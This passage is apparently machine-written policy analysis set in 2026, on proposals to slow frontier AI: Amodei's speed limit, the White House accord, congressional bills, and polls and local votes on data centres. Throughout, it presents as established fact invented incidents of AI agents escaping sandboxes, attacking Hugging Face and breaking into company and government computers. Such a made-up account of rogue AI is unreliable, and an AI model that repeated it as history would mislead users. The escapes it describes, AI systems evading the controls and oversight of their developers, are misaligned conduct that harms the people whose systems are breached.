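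The decision also brought only a short delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. Holding back a release mainly protects the public from misuse and from failures in everyday use. It offers less protection against the danger seen in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

On September 12, Amodei became the most prominent head of an AI company to call for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over enough computers to control the entire internet and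 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of the agreements could cause legal problems.
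- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He did not commit Anthropic to slowing down by any particular amount on its own.

He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. The experiment by Chen and colleagues partly supports him, since it suggests that researchers can now make quick progress on alignment problems that they can measure. But the experiment does not show that a year or two would be enough to solve problems that they cannot measure.

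In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though his position is easy to confuse with support for a pause. He does not want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

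The argument that a pause is infeasible also applies, at least partly, to a slowdown. Both need rivals to cooperate, and inspectors could more easily verify that training had stopped than that it had slowed to an agreed rate. But a country with a lead can slow down for a while without its rivals' cooperation, as long as it keeps some of that lead. Amodei's plan therefore depends on the size of the American lead, which he wants to protect with export controls.

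### Five principles and a speed limit

The November essay turns these ideas into an outline for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

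Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A simple calculation shows why such a wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. Suppose that a company normally takes *d* days to build each generation, and that a wait of *w* days adds to that time in full. It then completes

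365 / (d + w)

generations a year.

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The rule's 60- or 90-day wait would slow progress by only a quarter to a third if each generation took 180 days to develop, but by two-thirds or more if each took 30 days. However fast AI became at research, a company could complete at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

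The real effect would probably be smaller, because engineers could use older models to help prepare the next one during the wait. The law would also need a good definition of "much stronger", or a company could avoid triggering the rule by releasing a series of small improvements. And while the wait would limit the number of generations, it wouldn't limit how much more capable each one could be.

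### How rivals and critics responded

Amodei's competitors mostly agreed with him, at least in principle. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed the call. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. He also warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

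OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, at the end of November. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model reached an agreed threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model.

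One of the measures OpenAI suggests for locating these thresholds is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is cheap to measure, and companies could compare scores if they all used the same text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. But it is a poor measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, but it has not specified the first threshold or what a company would have to show to pass it.

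David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulations to benefit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had a similar suspicion, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he wanted public authorities to regulate AI companies more aggressively without letting them design the rules.

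Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He especially criticizes embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Karpf expects that evaluators will either earn far less than the engineers they watch, and so apply for jobs at the company, or receive high salaries from funders who are also invested in it. This reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

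Amodei had already answered part of this by asking governments to require evaluators by law, but the question of who pays them remains. METR's October review is some evidence against Karpf's prediction, because METR publicly called Anthropic's risk report inadequate while depending on Anthropic for access. But one critical review does not show that evaluators would stay independent for years or that they could stop a company from ignoring them.

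The claim that the plan simply protects Anthropic also has a weakness. A mandatory wait between generations would most hurt whichever company was improving fastest, while a freeze that kept every company in its current position would greatly benefit the leader.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads the industry, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so the improvement is not worth the extra speed. He points out that Amodei also thinks a company can influence its rivals from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed without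 losing all its influence.

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legislative plan. Like Amodei, he wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both think the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the companies. The accord's single page of text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

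The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out one by one:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and attempts by a model to break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
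3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may develop AI or sets a point at which it must stop. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so signing may have changed little. The outside auditor could become important if companies let auditors publish their findings, since that would give outsiders some of the evidence they now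 lack.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, OpenAI announced products that would let AI act more independently.

### The United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. But after the meeting, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said the United States intended to keep its lead, Condon reports.

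China's official position allows for cooperation on safety but not for an agreement that would slow only China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said people should keep AI under their control. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries that obstruct AI development elsewhere, and Chinese officials could apply that description to American export controls. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement, which gives China a reason to distrust the offer.

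A hotline between two governments could stop one from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other, and help both contain it, but it would not slow the technology down. Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. OpenAI did not disclose until September what its agents had done on American government websites in the summer.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed a stronger agreement, the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But they had come close to nuclear war the previous October and had been negotiating about tests for years, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty.

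### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law to slow frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
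- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals and to a slowdown in the strict sense. It has one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until the middle of 2028. Amodei warned that agents could take over the internet before then, sometime between March and September 2027.

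### What the attempts show

OpenAI twice stopped part of its training for a few weeks and remained a leading developer. It did so without an agreement, a law or a promise from its competitors. This is evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible, but it applies only to pauses much shorter than a developer's lead. Nobody has tried a pause of six months, and no two companies have agreed to stop together.

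The pauses also did little to slow AI as a whole. Chipmakers kept selling chips, competitors kept training models, and OpenAI kept running smaller experiments.

Commercial motives make it hard to interpret even these small steps. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman discussed a joint pause with staff when OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because the pause frees chips to serve paying customers. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the company would have sacrificed for safety, though this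 doesn't show that its concerns were insincere.

Most of what is known about the pauses comes from OpenAI. It chose which incidents to describe and when to announce that training had resumed. Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House accord, that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the first break-ins and executives had dismissed their concerns. The company's account of a careful response is therefore incomplete.

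No case isolates the effect of a slowdown on risk. OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than the one in July, but the model, the task and the security had all changed in between, and two incidents are too few to show a trend. A better test would give the same model the same tasks in copies of the old and new sandboxes, with no route to the real internet.

Counting real incidents would take a very long time. Anthropic counted three escapes in 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If a safety measure halved that rate, Anthropic would need more than two million runs both before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, it would have measured how often models escape from tests, which may not indicate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

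## Surveys of researchers and the public

A long slowdown would need the consent of voters, who can replace a government that imposes one, and the cooperation of researchers, who would have to work under its rules. Surveys are good evidence about whether either group would agree to a slowdown, but very weak evidence about whether it would work, because a majority can favour a policy that fails.

### What researchers wanted in 2023

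In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was what rate of global AI progress over the following five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
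| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as in 2023 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. The question told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slower progress lacked majority support even without the risk that a careless rival would take the lead.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. People can hold these views and still want faster progress if they doubt that extra time would reduce the danger or think the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

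Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and the rest may have had different views. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. No one tested a second wording of the question about pace, so a different one might have produced a majority for slowing down or for speeding up.

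The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents were thinking about the models of 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers.

### Newer surveys of researchers

University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, a third thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

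The UCL survey covered more than 90 countries and included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk was not researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which the median answer to one question put the chance of extinction at 5%. A researcher who gives that estimate may still worry more about something much more likely, such as disinformation.

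Opinion may have changed since 2023, when about a third of the AI researchers surveyed preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Some of that difference may come from the questions. The 2023 survey asked about AI progress in general, which includes most respondents' own work, whereas a slowdown at the frontier would mainly affect a few large companies. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researchers. Still, a rise in support would make sense after the escapes of 2026 and would fit with the letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July.

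### What Americans say about the pace

Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from that year and found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
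| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | The same, with stopping or slowing to last until safety can be evaluated | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% too quickly |

Each poll has a margin of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points. In the Fox News poll, a majority already thought AI was moving too quickly in January, before the summer's incidents. Each pollster asked a different question, so the differences between the polls do not measure how much those incidents changed people's minds.

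AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is among the more reliable of these polls because its panel is a random sample of American households, not volunteers. Only 8% of respondents thought AI was developing too slowly, while 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. They might want laws to catch up instead. In the polls that asked whether AI was moving too fast, 54% to 59% of Republicans agreed, but only 41% told CBS News that companies should slow down or stop.

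Americans also have little confidence in the politicians who would run a slowdown. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. People who support slowing AI in principle might therefore not support a law that gave either party's officials the power to do it.

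### Slow down, stop or ban until safe

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and offered similar choices. In the CBS News poll, 55% of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, including 12% who wanted a complete stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, the figures were 77% and 30%. These differences are much too large to be sampling error.

One likely reason is that Quinnipiac's question gave a purpose and an end point. Respondents could choose to slow or stop "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds more reasonable than stopping for no stated reason. The condition is also fairly easy to meet, because an evaluation can be complete even if it finds that a system is dangerous.

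The news may also explain part of the difference. CBS News finished its poll on September 18, two days before an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, and OpenAI announced its second pause while Quinnipiac was still interviewing. To separate the effects of wording and news, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and ask each half a different one of the two questions.

In both polls, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

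A poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its October 2025 statement found more support for stopping. The institute questioned 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the results included:

- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.
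- 64% wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever.
- 57% thought the same about expert-level AI, a less advanced kind.
- 5% wanted development to go ahead as quickly as possible.

At least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, because the two shares add up to 137%. Many people therefore seem to approve of any measure that sounds cautious, so asking about each measure separately cannot show which one they would choose. When pollsters make people choose, as CBS News and Quinnipiac did, slowing down is the most common choice.

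The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI for now disagreed about what should happen later. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of adults thought it should never be developed, while 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement would end only with both scientific agreement and strong public support. If 30% of the public remained opposed whatever scientists found, the ban could last long after scientists were satisfied.

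The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such restrictions. In its poll, it explained terms such as "superhuman AI" to respondents and asked them about benefits and risks, which may have helped them give informed answers but may also have influenced them. The institute overstated one of the results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in its announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll showed only that 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The other 95% includes everyone who gave a different answer, including people who wanted a ban, people who wanted moderate regulation and people who had no opinion.

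Public support for pausing AI dates back to at least 2023. In a survey that year of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States, 59% supported that year's public letters about AI risk, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). No government imposed a pause, so majority support was not enough to bring one about.

### Why people want AI to slow down

More people want AI to slow down than fear that it will end the human race, so some supporters of a slowdown must have other reasons. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. The figure was 43% in a 2023 YouGov poll that Roussel and colleagues cite.

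About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

A slowdown designed to prevent an existential catastrophe might do little for people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Most of the proposals would let companies keep selling the models they already have, and those models can replace workers even if nobody trains a better one. People who supported a slowdown to save their jobs could turn against it if they lost their jobs anyway.

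### Rivalry with China

The main political argument against slowing AI in the United States is that China would take the lead. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an advocacy group that surveys American voters, summarizes the objection that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China". None of the five questions that Hendrix compared mentions China. The CBS News and Quinnipiac questions ask what American companies should do, so taken literally they are about American companies slowing down alone, but respondents may not have considered what Chinese companies would do.

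In AP-NORC's survey, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a highly important goal for the government's AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. These results suggest that the argument that a slowdown would put China ahead does not persuade most people. But respondents rated each goal separately, without having to choose between them, so a voter could rate human control higher and still oppose a slowdown that put China ahead.

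A pollster could test this by telling a random half of respondents that Chinese companies would not slow down, then asking all respondents whether American companies should. With 2,000 respondents, the poll could detect a change in support of about five percentage points. A third version could say that China had agreed to slow down too. That version would be closest to what Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose, since both want an agreement with China.

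These polls also cover only Americans, so they don't show whether people in China would support a slowdown or how much their support would matter to their government. The UCL survey is international but covers only researchers.

### Votes on data centres

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, but on November 3, 2026, some Americans voted on concrete measures to restrict the construction of data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 such local measures in 10 states. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against the data centres in all but one.

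Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

These voters gave up the jobs, investment and tax revenue that data centres bring, but they can still use AI models that run in another town. The results also probably overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where many residents are already angry.

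The voters' stated reasons had little to do with existential risk. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water use and noise.

The limits reflect those concerns. A data centre just below 25 megawatts could still hold more than 10,000 H100 chips. According to the timetable in MIRI's draft treaty, that many chips could exceed the treaty's training limit in 28 hours.

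Local bans could slow AI a little if enough towns adopted them and companies struggled to find other sites. But a company could answer most of the objections by paying for its own power supply, using less water and building further from people's homes. Many voters who objected might then accept the data centre, even though the models trained there would be just as dangerous.
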